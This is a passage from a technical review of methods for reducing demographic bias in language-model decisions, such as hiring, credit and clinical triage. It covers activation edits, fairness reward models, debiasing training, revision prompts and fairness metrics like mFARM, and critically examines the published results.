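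A model's outputs can change even when information about a group remains in its vectors. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), a classifier identified a person's original gender from Llama 2 7B's vectors with 78% accuracy. After standard methods switched the model's word predictions to the other gender, the accuracy was 89% to 99%. A nonlinear method lowered it to 63%. These methods replace one gender with the other, whereas Karvonen and Marks's edit moves both to a midpoint, so the results are only indirect evidence about that edit.

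That edit largely removed the gaps in decisions. Karvonen and Marks computed the directions from Tamkin's synthetic scenarios and tested them on real résumés, applying the edit to every word in every layer. The gaps in the four open models usually fell below 1 point and always fell below 2.5 points. The same directions also worked with descriptions of different companies and with the top-10% rule.

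The edits also worked when résumés signalled race differently. In one test, the résumés had no names but listed membership of an alumni network. Models favoured alumni of Howard University and Morehouse College, both historically Black, over alumni of Georgetown and Emory. The edit mostly removed this gap, although the researchers had computed it from texts that signalled race in other ways. College names also suggest prestige and location, so the best evidence that race caused the gap is that a race-specific edit reduced it.

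The table shows two side effects. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the interview rates come from the realistic setting.

| Model | MMLU score, before → after | Interview rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

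Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias. This can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise in Gemma-3 12B. Even if the racial and gender gaps had both been 12 points, raising every candidate to the rate for Black women would have increased the average by only 12 points. The edit probably also made the model more lenient in general. For a bank, approving a quarter more applicants would be a major change in lending policy, even if the decisions were fair.

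The résumés also had no record of who was qualified, so the study could not measure EOD. Its main measure is the gap in interview rates, which can be small even when there are many flips, as in Young and Matthews's triage study.

### Averaging over a race subspace

Nguyen and Tan used a method called distributed alignment search, which uses the model's own decisions, to look for a larger part of the model's activations that they call a race subspace. A subspace is a set of directions, and theirs had 500 dimensions out of Gemma's 2,048 and 1,000 out of LLaMA's 3,072.

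Suppose the model would admit Scott, who has good grades, but would reject the same applicant under the name Deandre. The method takes the activations for Scott's application and replaces the part inside a candidate subspace with the matching part from an application by someone called Deandre, whose grades may be different. If the subspace contains what the model inferred from the name and nothing else, the model should now decide as if Scott's application had Deandre's name on it. With H(t) for Scott's activations and H(s) for Deandre's, the replacement is

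H′ = P⊥H(t) + P H(s)

where P keeps only the part of a vector inside the subspace and P⊥ keeps the rest. Training adjusts the subspace until the decisions match as often as possible. For Gemma, they matched in up to 85% of test cases, where chance would give about half. For LLaMA, the best result was between 72% and 74%.

Because the training replaces one name with another, the subspace could encode gender or anything else a name suggests, as well as race. The researchers used equal numbers of male and female names, but this does not separate race from gender within the subspace.

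To reduce bias, they replaced the part of the activation inside the subspace with its average over many applicants, in one layer and only at the last word of the prompt. On admissions, Gemma's bias score fell from 13.54 to 5.75, and its overall acceptance rate rose by 5 points. On hiring, with a subspace trained for that task, the score fell from 8.55 to 5.31. Deleting the subspace lowered the admissions score further, to 2.60, but made Gemma reject every job applicant. Both research teams found that replacing activations with a typical value was safer than setting them to zero.

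The next test was whether a subspace from one setting would reduce bias in another. The table gives Gemma's bias scores, with two controls: deleting a random 500-dimensional subspace and averaging all the layer's activations. The last column shows the increase in acceptance rate, in points, from race averaging.

| Subspace from → used on | No edit | Race averaging | Random deletion | Whole-layer averaging | Acceptance rate |
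|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions → hiring | 7.28 | 2.67 | 3.95 | 20.67 | +4.3 |
| Sentences → list | 9.50 | 3.11 | 6.52 | 15.19 | −37.2 |
| Race implied → race stated | 22.32 | 4.83 | 23.03 | 5.05 | +20.5 |
| Hiring → admissions | 11.91 | 8.32 | 13.32 | 10.87 | +0.4 |
| List → sentences | 10.94 | 6.44 | 11.99 | 7.31 | +2.1 |
| Race stated → race implied | 12.04 | 4.41 | 17.36 | 20.71 | +12.4 |

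The random deletion achieved almost three-quarters of the reduction seen in the transfer from admissions to hiring, which makes the transfer less impressive. The difference between 2.67 and 3.95 is also small compared with the variation between samples. Gemma's unedited score on the same admissions prompt ranged from 10.94 to 13.54 across the paper's tests.

The edit clearly failed when the researchers presented the profile as a bulleted list instead of sentences. The score fell, but so did the acceptance rate, from about 41% to 4%. Nguyen and Tan describe this as a change of format, but their example prompts also differ in wording. The sentence prompt tells Gemma to be very selective, with an acceptance rate of 1%, while the list prompt tells it to "consider carefully", with a rate of 20%. Either the format or the wording could have caused the failure. A subspace trained on the list did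 work on sentences, which the authors found puzzling.

Gemma favoured white applicants when it had to infer race from names, but when the prompt stated the applicant's race, it accepted 57% of Black applicants and only 19% of white applicants. Race averaging narrowed this gap, but averaging the whole layer narrowed it almost as much, so the improvement may have had little to do with the race subspace.

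The method helped LLaMA little. On admissions, averaging cut the score from 14.20 to 9.58, but the model then favoured white applicants over Asian ones, reversing its original preference. On hiring, the score rose from 26.79 to 37.84. When the researchers used the admissions subspace on hiring, LLaMA accepted every applicant.

### Explanations for the disagreement

Karvonen and Marks knew about Nguyen and Tan's results, and took their directions from synthetic scenarios partly to test whether an edit could transfer after all. They conclude that their edit transfers robustly, whereas Nguyen and Tan conclude that a universal representation of race "remains elusive". The studies differ in too many respects to contradict each other directly.

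| | Nguyen and Tan | Karvonen and Marks |
|---|---|---|
| Models edited | 2 and 3 billion parameters | 12 to 27 billion parameters |
| Part edited | 500 or 1,000 dimensions | One direction each for race and gender |
| Where | One layer, last word | Every layer, every word |
| Found from | Decisions on one task and prompt | Average activations over varied scenarios |
| Main measure | Variation across names for each profile | Gap in interview rates |

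Part of the disagreement comes from the measures. Nguyen and Tan's bias score counts every profile on which the name changes a decision, while Karvonen and Marks's gap lets opposite changes cancel out. After the transfer from admissions to hiring, Gemma accepted 70.75% of white applicants and 70.00% of Black applicants, compared with 70.50% and 60.75% before. By Karvonen and Marks's measure, the gap would be less than 1 point, as good as their own results. The random deletion would also look good, with a gap of 1.75 points. But the choice of measure does not explain why Gemma rejected almost everyone when the profile was presented as a list.

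Larger models may represent race more consistently, which could help an edit transfer, although in Nguyen and Tan's study the edit transferred better in the smaller model. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, also show that a direction can transfer in a model of 2 billion parameters. They computed an "expertise" direction from the difference between sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". In a version of Karvonen and Marks's hiring task, adding this direction raised Gemma-2 2B's hiring rate from 50% to 75%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 25%. The direction represents competence rather than race, so this result shows only that a small model can reuse some directions on a new task.

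The number of places edited could matter because information from earlier words can reach the last word at every layer. Nguyen and Tan changed only the last word's activations in one layer, so information about race could still reach it from the applicant's name in later layers. Karvonen and Marks changed the activations of every word in every layer, which left fewer ways for that information to reach the last word. This would explain why some bias survived Nguyen and Tan's edit, but not why the edit made the model reject so many applicants in the list format.

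Reducing bias doesn't always require editing many layers, however. In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) edited only the inputs to the model's final step, where it chooses the next word. They used template sentences such as "The gender of this sensitive person is" to find the individual values, or neurons, that contributed most to biased predictions, then held those neurons at a constant value. They tested the model on different sentences. In Llama 3.2 3B, the gap between how often the model chose stereotypical and anti-stereotypical pronouns fell from 91 points to 19 or 3, depending on how the researchers picked the neurons.

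In Llama 3.1 8B, changing randomly chosen neurons reduced bias less. Lin and colleagues' results are therefore evidence that neither model size nor the number of layers is a complete explanation. But they tested for stereotypes, not decisions about applicants.

The failure with lists seems most likely to come from how the researchers found each edit. Nguyen and Tan trained a 500-dimensional subspace, about a quarter of the dimensions of Gemma's activations at that point, to predict decisions on one kind of prompt. It could easily include features of that kind of prompt, or of the decision itself, that play a different role in other prompts. Karvonen and Marks's directions had much less room to fit such details, and averaging over more than 100 scenarios should cancel out much of what is specific to any one prompt. Neither study varied these factors separately, so this remains a hypothesis.

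To investigate why the race subspace failed, researchers could apply Karvonen and Marks's edit to Gemma 2B on Nguyen and Tan's admissions task, using both sentences and lists with the same wording and stated acceptance rate. If the edit worked in both formats, model size could not explain the failure. They could then restrict the edit to one layer and the last word. If it still worked, the number of places edited would not explain the failure either, leaving the method of finding the direction as the main candidate.

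If the edit failed on Gemma 2B, the researchers would need to repeat the test on larger models from the same family, together with Nguyen and Tan's method. Every test should include random edits of the same size and report the flip rate, the gap between groups and the acceptance rate.

### Reusing an edit after fine-tuning

A bank that computes a direction and later fine-tunes its model also needs to know whether the direction still works. No published study appears to have tested this for a fairness edit or independently repeated Karvonen and Marks's edit. Arcuschin and colleagues replicated the bias but did not edit any activations.

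Geometrically, an old edit could go wrong in two ways. One is that fine-tuning shifts the activations. Suppose the groups' average projections move from 4 and 2 to 6 and 4. The midpoint is now 5, but the old edit still sets every vector's projection to 3, below both averages. The groups still end up at the same value, so the gap may stay closed, but the model could become much stricter or more lenient with everyone.

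The other problem is that fine-tuning rotates the direction. If the cosine between the old and new directions is c, the old edit removes only a fraction c² of the difference between the groups along the new direction. That is 81% when c is 0.9 and 25% when c is 0.5.

Evidence from other uses of activation editing suggests that directions still partly work after further training. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) took vectors that improve mathematical reasoning from one version of a model and applied them to another. Vectors from fine-tuned versions gave the original models 28% to 74% of the improvement that the originals got from their own vectors. The bank would instead transfer a direction from an original model to a fine-tuned one, and it would be a different kind of direction.

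The bank would have to test the decisions themselves, because comparing the old and new directions would not be a reliable check. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) studied whether models admit to using hints. In Qwen-3.5 9B, directions had cosine similarities of 0.30 to 0.64 with each other but no effect on behaviour. In Gemma-3 12B, a vector computed on one data set worked on another even though the two data sets' directions were not closely aligned.

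Further training can also change how much a protected attribute matters. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) compared ten models before and after they were trained to follow instructions. They estimated that the hiring advantage grew from roughly 3% to 13% for women and from 2% to 10% for Black candidates. In Olmo-3 32B, an open model, the change in how race and gender affected the decision was concentrated in the deeper layers. An edit calibrated before such training would have been designed for a much smaller effect.

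The bank could recompute Karvonen and Marks's directions after each round of fine-tuning instead of relying on old ones. This only requires running the contrasting texts through the new model and averaging the results, whereas Nguyen and Tan's method needs about 2,000 training examples for each task and a new search. The bank could also add other attributes at the same time. Karvonen and Marks's edit covers only race and gender, but Wang and colleagues found that the same training increased the penalty for disabled candidates from roughly 3% to 8%.

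## Experiments with fairness training and correction reused on new tasks

The bank would have to recompute Karvonen and Marks's directions for each new model. A component that works only on written text avoids this problem, because every language model produces text. The bank could build or download the component once and attach it to each new model.

### A scorer for written reasoning

Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, built a component of this kind. Their Fairness Reward Model is a small language model that rates how fair each step of another model's reasoning is. They built and used it as follows:

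1. Four Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters reasoned about 4,395 questions from the BBQ stereotype benchmark, many times each, which produced 255,000 reasoning steps.
2. GPT-4o-mini labelled each step as biased or unbiased. It called about a fifth of them biased.
3. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to predict these labels. It gives any reasoning step a score between 0 (biased) and 1 (fair).
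4. For each new decision, a language model writes 32 separate chains of reasoning, each ending in an answer. A chain's score, r, is the average score of its steps.
5. Each chain votes for its answer with a weight proportional to exp(r/τ), and the answer with the largest total wins.

The scores matter more when the setting τ is lower. Suppose 20 chains cite a defendant's race, score 0.70 and conclude that the defendant is high-risk, while 12 chains ignore race, score 0.93 and conclude low-risk. These scores are close to those of a real pair of chains in the study. At τ = 0.2, each low-risk chain has exp(0.23/0.2) ≈ 3.2 times the weight of a high-risk one, so the low-risk conclusion wins. At τ = 0.8, the ratio is only 1.3 and the high-risk conclusion wins.

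The training labels were rough. Three of the researchers labelled 100 steps each, and GPT-4o-mini agreed with them 75% of the time, which they call substantial agreement. But two people who each labelled a random four-fifths of the steps unbiased would agree 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, averaged 0.23 between GPT-4o-mini and the researchers, compared with 0.61 among the researchers.

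### The scorer on real decisions

The tests moved from stereotype questions to three other tasks. Llama 3.2 3B predicted whether defendants in COMPAS would reoffend, decided whether to remove online comments, and chose which of four occupations matched a biography. The table compares the weighted vote with the methods that don't use the scorer.

| Task and protected attribute | Gaps in error rates | Accuracy |
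|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, race | False-positive gap 25% to 75% smaller | No significant loss |
| Comments, religion and sexual orientation | Up to 40% smaller | About 4 points higher |
| Occupations, gender | More than 20% smaller | No significant loss |

The improvements were significant compared with both a single chain and an ordinary majority vote of 32 chains. Majority voting alone sometimes widened the gaps, and an instruction to be fair narrowed some of them but greatly reduced accuracy.

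However, large gaps remained. Hall and colleagues add the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates, so their figure is twice AOD. For comments about religion, this figure started above 60 points and fell by more than 10. No gap in comment moderation shrank by more than 40%, so decisions on comments about Christians and Muslims still differed greatly.

They then used the same scorer on Mistral 7B, although it had not been trained on that model's reasoning. On biographies, the gender gap fell by about a third, and the model kept most of its accuracy gain from voting. On COMPAS, accuracy rose by more than 10% and the combined gap in error rates fell, but the gap in true-positive rates (EOD) was wider than under a majority vote.

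The researchers reused the scorer unchanged on Mistral, but they changed the voting rule by lowering τ from 0.2 to 0.01. At 0.01, a chain that scores 0.05 higher than another has about 148 times its weight, so one or two chains can determine the decision. To choose τ for its own model, the bank would need past outcomes and its customers' group membership. A lower τ isn't always better. With Llama, reducing it to 0.01 narrowed the gaps further on COMPAS and biographies but not on comments.

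The scorer's success also depended on how the researchers labelled its training data. A version trained to judge whole chains by whether they reached BBQ's correct answer widened both gaps on COMPAS, so a scorer trained on stereotype questions can also make decisions less fair.

The scorer's main limitation for hiring and lending is that it can only detect bias that appears in the text. The COMPAS prompts stated the defendant's race, and some reasoning chains openly cited it as a risk factor. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, the reasoning behind biased decisions never mentioned race, so the scorer would have had little to act on. Hall and colleagues expect the scorer to miss subtle bias of this kind.

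The scorer can also misjudge open bias, because it counts every step equally. A chain that cited a stereotype about African-American defendants but concluded that the risk was low scored 0.744, while one that used the stereotype to conclude that the risk was high scored 0.745. The scorer's documentation lists high-stakes decisions as outside its intended use, which would rule out the bank's credit decisions.

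### Training a model to correct its own reasoning

Another approach teaches the decision model itself to notice and repair biased reasoning. In *Self-Debias*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-8B in three stages. They first collected fair explanations from GPT-4o for 10,000 BBQ questions, along with answers from the untrained model. Qwen learned to give the fair explanation both directly and after seeing the untrained model's worse answer.

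In the second stage, the researchers cut the explanations at a random step and trained the model to prefer a fair continuation over a biased one from the same beginning. This penalises the biased part of an explanation but not the sound part before it. In the third stage, the model repeatedly revised its answers to 5,000 unlabelled questions. If the last three versions of an answer reached the same conclusion, the researchers used the final one as new training material.

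Feng and colleagues report repeating the whole procedure on Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows some of the published scores, where higher is better.

| Test | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 95.2 | 97.0 | 69.8 | 97.0 |
| Income prediction | 63.1 | 67.1 | 21.6 | 67.1 |
| Credit | 52.2 | 65.8 | 11.6 | 65.8 |
| Toxic comments | 72.4 | 72.1 | 67.3 | 72.1 |

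The two "after" columns are identical, even though the models' scores were far apart before training. Across all training stages and benchmarks, 56 of the 64 scores for the trained Llama match those for the trained Qwen to the decimal, which would almost never happen with two different models. The most likely explanation is a copying error, especially since one row of identical scores has an average of 81.7 in one table and 81.4 in the other. Until someone corrects the table, it is not evidence that the procedure works on a second model.

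The Qwen results are still informative because the model's score on the credit task rose by 13.6 points, although it was trained only on BBQ-style questions and not on credit decisions. But the study reports only an overall score for each task, not separate results for men and women, so we can't tell whether SPD or EOD improved. A model can get better at predicting credit risk while the gap between men and women widens, as may have happened to Qwen2.5-7B in Li and colleagues' test.

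Even a sound replication on Llama would have shown something different from Hall's test on Mistral, because Feng and colleagues repeated a training recipe, while Hall and colleagues reused a finished component. With the recipe, the bank would have to train again each time it changed models and wouldn't know the result until afterwards. Reusing the component would require only a fresh test and perhaps a new τ.

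### A revision prompt from social psychology

In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of reuse. They wrote instructions for language models based on five techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people. In one, counter-stereotypical imaging, the model identifies the stereotype, imagines a person who contradicts it and describes that person in detail. In another, individuation, the model focuses on facts about the individual instead of the group.

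The researchers applied these techniques by fine-tuning models with LoRA on 500 worked examples, mixed with 100 general ones. They also put the instructions in the prompt, or had the model answer first and then revise its answer using a technique. The table shows how far training alone and revision alone reduced bias, in percentage points. CrowS-Pairs measures whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences, and WinoBias measures whether it matches pronouns to occupations by stereotype.

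| Model | Method | CrowS-Pairs | BBQ, ambiguous | WinoBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Training | 0.7 | −0.3 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Revision | 11.8 | 4.2 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Training | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Revision | 15.4 | 2.1 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Training | 0.1 | −0.1 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Revision | 15.0 | 3.9 | 6.4 |

Training alone changed very little, while revision worked on all three models. Revision is easy to reuse because it is only a prompt, which the bank could copy to any model. It roughly doubles the running time because the model has to answer twice.

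Feng and colleagues had found the opposite when they asked untrained models to review their answers. Qwen3-8B's average score across eight benchmarks fell from 77.5 to 64.0, and its credit score fell from 52.2 to 33.2. Raj's detailed steps may work better than Feng's general request. The two teams also used different measures. On BBQ with Llama 3.1 8B, Feng's review step lowered accuracy from 69.8% to 50.2%, while Raj's lowered the bias score on ambiguous questions from 7.4 to 2.3. These results are compatible because BBQ's bias score can improve while accuracy falls.

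A model can also appear unbiased by avoiding an answer. When Llama 3.1 8B completed open-ended sentences, training plus revision cut a harm score from 0.96 to 0.10 on a scale of 0 to 6, but the score for refusing or deflecting rose from 0.10 to 1.94 out of a maximum of 2. The outputs would be useless in practice despite the low harm score, as with the tabular models that approved almost nobody.

None of Raj's bias tests involves a decision about a person. *Debias RAG* (Chu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes another add-on that needs no fine-tuning. It looks up biased statements related to the question, rewrites them with the stereotyped terms swapped, and can add the results to the prompt. Its main benchmarks also measure stereotypes. Hall's scorer is therefore the only one of these components that researchers have reused unchanged on recorded decisions while measuring gaps between groups.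 It remains an assumption that the revision prompt, Chu's add-on or Feng's training would narrow a gap in loan approvals.

### From one protected attribute to others

Hall's tests do not show transfer to a new protected attribute. BBQ contains questions about race, gender, religion and sexual orientation, so the scorer's training probably covered all four. Raj and colleagues tested for such transfer by training Llama 3.1 8B on gender examples only. On average, each of the five techniques reduced bias on attributes absent from the training. The researchers had expected this because none of the techniques refers to a particular group, so a model can use an individual's record instead of a stereotype whether the stereotype concerns sex or age.

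The size of the effect is unclear because the paper gives the largest reduction as 14.8% in one place and 14.8 percentage points in another. Its chart shows percentage reductions, which suggests the smaller effect, where a bias score of 15 would fall to about 12.8.

Raj's results are compatible with the loss of accuracy about physical appearance that Paraschou and colleagues found after training on gender questions. Raj's training demonstrates a way of reasoning, while Paraschou's rewards the unbiased answer to particular questions. Raj's results are also averages over techniques and benchmarks, so they could include losses on individual tests.

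Another of Raj's experiments shows how an average can hide such a loss. Llama 3.1 8B completed sentences such as "The gay person was regarded as", and a classifier judged whether each description was negative. Adding the techniques to the prompt cut the overall share of negative descriptions from 10.7% to 5.6%. The table shows the results for sentences about how much respect a person receives, with 500 completions per group.

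| Groups compared | Negative, before | Negative, after | Gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black / white | 34.2% / 11.8% | 1.0% / 9.0% | 22.4 → 8.0 points |
| Woman / man | 3.4% / 6.0% | 2.8% / 6.8% | 2.6 → 4.0 points |
| Gay / straight | 34.2% / 36.0% | 2.6% / 17.6% | 1.8 → 15.0 points |

The same prompt narrowed and reversed the racial gap but opened a large gap by sexual orientation. The average of the three gaps rose only from 8.9 to 9.0 points, so it does not reflect either change. Negative descriptions of straight people halved, but descriptions of gay people improved much more. This is a loss of fairness under a metric that compares groups, even though both groups gained. The sentences came from only five templates, so one or two of them may account for much of the pattern.

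The revision prompt's effect also depended on the topic. It reduced negative descriptions from 20.9% to 13.1% in the sentences about respect, but raised them from 0.5% to 7.5% in sentences about people's occupations. A bank that adopts such a prompt to treat women fairly should therefore test it on age, race and every other protected attribute, using the kind of text the bank works with.

### Rewriting finished text

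If the bank can see only a vendor's finished text, it can still have another model rewrite it. Rewriting cannot turn a refusal into an approval, but it could matter for letters and advice. Islam (2026), in *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree*, studied such rewriting with climate change messages that GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 2.1 had written for different audiences. Islam compared 660 pairs of messages that differed only in the audience's gender and 1,980 pairs that differed only in its age group.

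Qwen2.5-7B proposed edits to one or both messages in a pair. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated how differently the original and edited pairs addressed their audiences. Islam accepted an edit only if DeepSeek's rating improved and the text stayed close to the original. Gemma 4 31B then rated the final pairs without being told the intended audiences or which messages Qwen had edited.

Islam measured disparity in two main ways. The first, the Persuasion Bias Index, comes from the words in each message:

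P = A + C + 0.1 × I

where A measures language about agency, C measures certainty and I measures commands. The persuasion gap is the difference in P between the two messages. The second measure, framing disparity, is a language model's judgment. The model rates from 0 to 3 how much the messages differ in assertiveness, certainty, directive force and warmth, and Islam averages the four ratings.

The accepted edits produced small improvements of about 0.01 to 0.03 on the 3-point scale. A flexible rule that allowed an edit to either message did better than always editing the one with the lower index, mostly because it edited more pairs. When Islam edited the same pairs without letting DeepSeek choose between the two messages, 57% to 64% of the flexible rule's advantage in framing disparity remained.

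Editing more pairs also created more chances to change the meaning. Automatic checks flagged a possible change in about 24% of all gender pairs under the flexible rule. One accepted rewrite changed both the age group addressed and an important recommendation. A mistake like that in a letter about loan terms would be worse than a difference in tone.

Islam also tested edits aimed only at the persuasion gap, without DeepSeek's approval. Substituting words by fixed rules reduced that gap for gender from 0.727 to 0.309, but framing disparity rose in evaluations by both Gemma and OLMo 3.1 32B, a second evaluator from another model family.

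| Edits aimed at the persuasion gap | Gender, Gemma | Gender, OLMo | Age, Gemma | Age, OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word substitutions | +0.053 | +0.063 | +0.041 | +0.053 |
| All of Qwen's rewrites | +0.090 | +0.103 | +0.068 | +0.094 |
| Qwen's rewrites that met limits on the gap and wording | +0.033 | +0.046 | +0.027 | +0.038 |

All 12 increases are statistically significant. Earlier studies had found that intrinsic and extrinsic metrics often do not change together, but here improving one made the other worse.

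An example shows how this can happen. Suppose two messages both have an agency score of 0.5, but their certainty scores are 0.5 and 0.1, so the persuasion gap is 0.4. Raising the second message's agency to 0.9 closes the gap. The messages now differ in agency as well as certainty, so a reader may find them less alike. Islam did not test whether this caused the increases. The index also leaves out warmth.

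### Why the judge that selects should not score

If the bank keeps only the edits that a judge rates as improvements, that judge's average rating has to improve, even if the edits are worthless. Suppose 100 rewrites make no real difference. The judge's disparity rating falls by 0.25 for 40 of them, rises by 0.25 for another 40 and stays the same for 20. The bank keeps the 40 that appear better and restores the original text in the other 60 pairs. The judge's average disparity rating across all 100 pairs therefore falls by 0.10.

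That false improvement is more than three times the largest reduction in framing disparity that Gemma measured for any of Islam's accepted edits. A second judge whose errors were unrelated to the first's would measure no change on average. The problem can arise even with a judge that always gives the same text the same rating, because the judge may have a fixed bias toward certain words, and selection will favour edits that happen to use them.

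A separate evaluator solves this only if it does not share the first judge's preferences, so agreement between model families is useful. When Islam always edited the message with the lower index, framing disparity between the genders fell by 0.010 in Gemma's scores, which could be chance, and by a significant 0.028 in OLMo's. For age, it fell by a significant 0.016 in both.

The evaluators agreed much less about individual pairs. They gave the same score to between 25% and 69% of pairs, depending on the quality they were rating, and OLMo's average ratings were up to 0.78 higher. A bank therefore can't compare last year's rating from one evaluator with this year's from another, because changing the evaluator could easily affect the rating more than the edits did. The same evaluator has to rate the original and edited texts together.

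Agreement between two language models also doesn't show that a customer would notice the difference. One person rated 160 of Islam's pairs, and those ratings correlated only weakly to modestly with the models' (0.21 to 0.35).

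## Studies of clinical decisions

Islam's evaluators counted every difference between two messages as a disparity, which makes sense when the reader's sex should not matter, but in medicine it sometimes should. A 30-year-old woman with sudden abdominal pain may have an ectopic pregnancy, a life-threatening condition that a man can't have. A model that recommended the same tests for her and for a man with the same pain would be wrong. Anyone who tests a clinical model for fairness first has to decide which differences a good doctor would also make.

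### Differences that matter clinically

Young and Matthews faced this problem in their study of triage, the sorting of emergency patients by urgency. They excluded obstetric patients and did not swap the sex of 22 others whose complaints were specific to one sex, such as prostate problems.

Age is harder to deal with because it is both a protected attribute and medical information. One prompt hid the patient's name, sex and age. With these details hidden, Gemini-3-Flash's agreement with the hospital's own triage fell only slightly, from 0.598 to 0.584 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but Nemotron-3-Super's fell from 0.436 to 0.208. Because the prompt removed all three details at once, the loss may not be due to age alone.

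The type of error matters too. In *mFARM*, Adappanavar, Shailya and colleagues (2025) describe a 78-year-old with dizziness, a numb left arm, a systolic blood pressure of 185 and a history of transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. Qwen2.5-7B answered that immediate intervention was needed when the prompt described the patient as a white man, but that it was not needed when the prompt described a Hispanic woman. These symptoms could mean a stroke, so a wrong "no" could leave the patient disabled, which is worse than an unnecessary urgent examination.

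Average odds difference (AOD) ignores this asymmetry. Suppose one model's rate of missed emergencies is 20 percentage points higher for women than for men, and another model's false alarm rate is 20 points higher for women, with no other gaps. AOD is 0.10 for both. Equal opportunity difference (EOD) is 0.20 for the first model and 0 for the second, so EOD is the better choice if missed emergencies are the main concern.

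EOD still needs a record of which patients were really emergencies, and hospital records reflect the decisions of staff who may have been biased. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reviews the evidence on pain treatment. In one group of emergency patients with similar pain scores, 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid. A model that copied those decisions perfectly would have an EOD of 0 when measured against them, even if they were biased.

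### How mFARM combines five kinds of disparity

Adappanavar and colleagues built two tests from the records of a large hospital. In the first, a model decides whether an emergency patient needs immediate intervention (6,800 cases). In the second, it decides whether an inpatient should receive opioid painkillers (1,812 cases). About half of the correct answers in each test are "yes". Each case has 13 versions. One omits all demographic details except age, and the other 12 combine four racial groups with male, female or intersex.

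Their fairness measure, mFARM, uses the probability the model gives to "yes" rather than its final answer. It has five parts:

- Mean difference: whether a group's probabilities are consistently higher or lower than those of the unlabelled version or of the other groups.
- Absolute deviation: whether one group's label moves the probability further, in either direction, than other labels do.
- Variance: whether the probabilities are more spread out for one group.
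- Distribution: whether the overall pattern of a group's probabilities differs from that of the unlabelled version.
- Correlation: whether a label has more effect on cases to which the model already gives a high probability.

For each part, the researchers make a set of comparisons between groups. A comparison c counts only if it is statistically significant, in which case it contributes its effect size, s. With C comparisons in total, the score for that part is

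F = 1 − (1/C) × Σ s (over the significant comparisons)

and the overall score is the geometric mean of the five:

mFARM = (F₁ × F₂ × F₃ × F₄ × F₅)^(1/5)

A score of 1 means the tests found no disparity. Because the formula multiplies the component scores, one very low score lowers the total more than it would in an ordinary average.

The variance part can catch a problem that statistical parity misses. In the paper's example, a model gives four patients in one group probabilities between 0.68 and 0.72, and four clinically identical patients in another group 0.95, 0.45, 0.90 and 0.50. Both groups average 0.70, but the second group's probabilities vary far more.

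A weakness of the first two parts is that their effect size measures how often one probability exceeds another, but not by how much. If the words "Hispanic woman" lowered one model's probability by 0.001 in every case, the effect size would be 1, the maximum, although hardly any decision would change. If they lowered another model's probability drastically in one case out of ten and didn't change it in the rest, the effect size would be only 0.1, even though the second model could do much more harm.

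### Fairness before and after LoRA

Adappanavar and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. Two of them, BioMistral and BioLlama, are versions of Mistral and Llama 3 that their developers had already adapted to biomedical text.

| Task and model | Accuracy, before → after | mFARM, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Triage, BioLlama | 0.492 → 0.738 | 0.847 → 0.883 |
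| Triage, Qwen | 0.632 → 0.742 | 0.690 → 0.628 |
| Triage, Mistral | 0.513 → 0.732 | 0.916 → 0.675 |
| Triage, BioMistral | 0.512 → 0.737 | 0.474 → 0.720 |
| Opioids, BioLlama | 0.512 → 0.854 | 0.674 → 0.672 |
| Opioids, Qwen | 0.734 → 0.871 | 0.669 → 0.772 |
| Opioids, Mistral | 0.500 → 0.852 | 0.706 → 0.899 |
| Opioids, BioMistral | 0.742 → 0.866 | 0.795 → 0.670 |

Accuracy rose in all eight cases, but fairness rose in four and fell in four, so the paper's conclusion that accuracy and fairness reinforce each other is too optimistic. One of its tables understates Mistral's drop on triage by giving the starting score as 0.716, while the detailed results show 0.916. The published totals also differ somewhat from the geometric means of their published parts, but recalculating from the parts still shows BioMistral improving on triage, from 0.50 to 0.73.

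These results don't contradict Taraghi and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning often made models less fair. One reason fairness can fall is that several of the original models gave nearly everyone the same answer, which treats every group alike but produces an accuracy of about 0.5 on these balanced tests. BioLlama, Mistral and BioMistral all started at about that accuracy on triage, so Mistral's initial fairness score of 0.916 may partly reflect its failure to distinguish urgent from non-urgent patients. Once it began to distinguish them, the demographic labels had more chance to influence its answers.

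BioMistral started with a low fairness score despite an accuracy near 0.5, which is possible because mFARM measures probabilities. A model can answer "yes" to everyone while giving that answer a slightly lower probability for some groups. The rise in its score from 0.474 to 0.720 therefore shows that its probabilities became more even across groups, but not that more patients received equal decisions.

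Which model scores as fairest after fine-tuning also depends on the metric. BioMistral had the best statistical parity score of the four models on triage (0.95, where 1 is ideal), while BioLlama had the best mFARM score. The paper gives no parity scores for the original models, so readers cannot tell whether gaps in decisions grew or shrank with fine-tuning.

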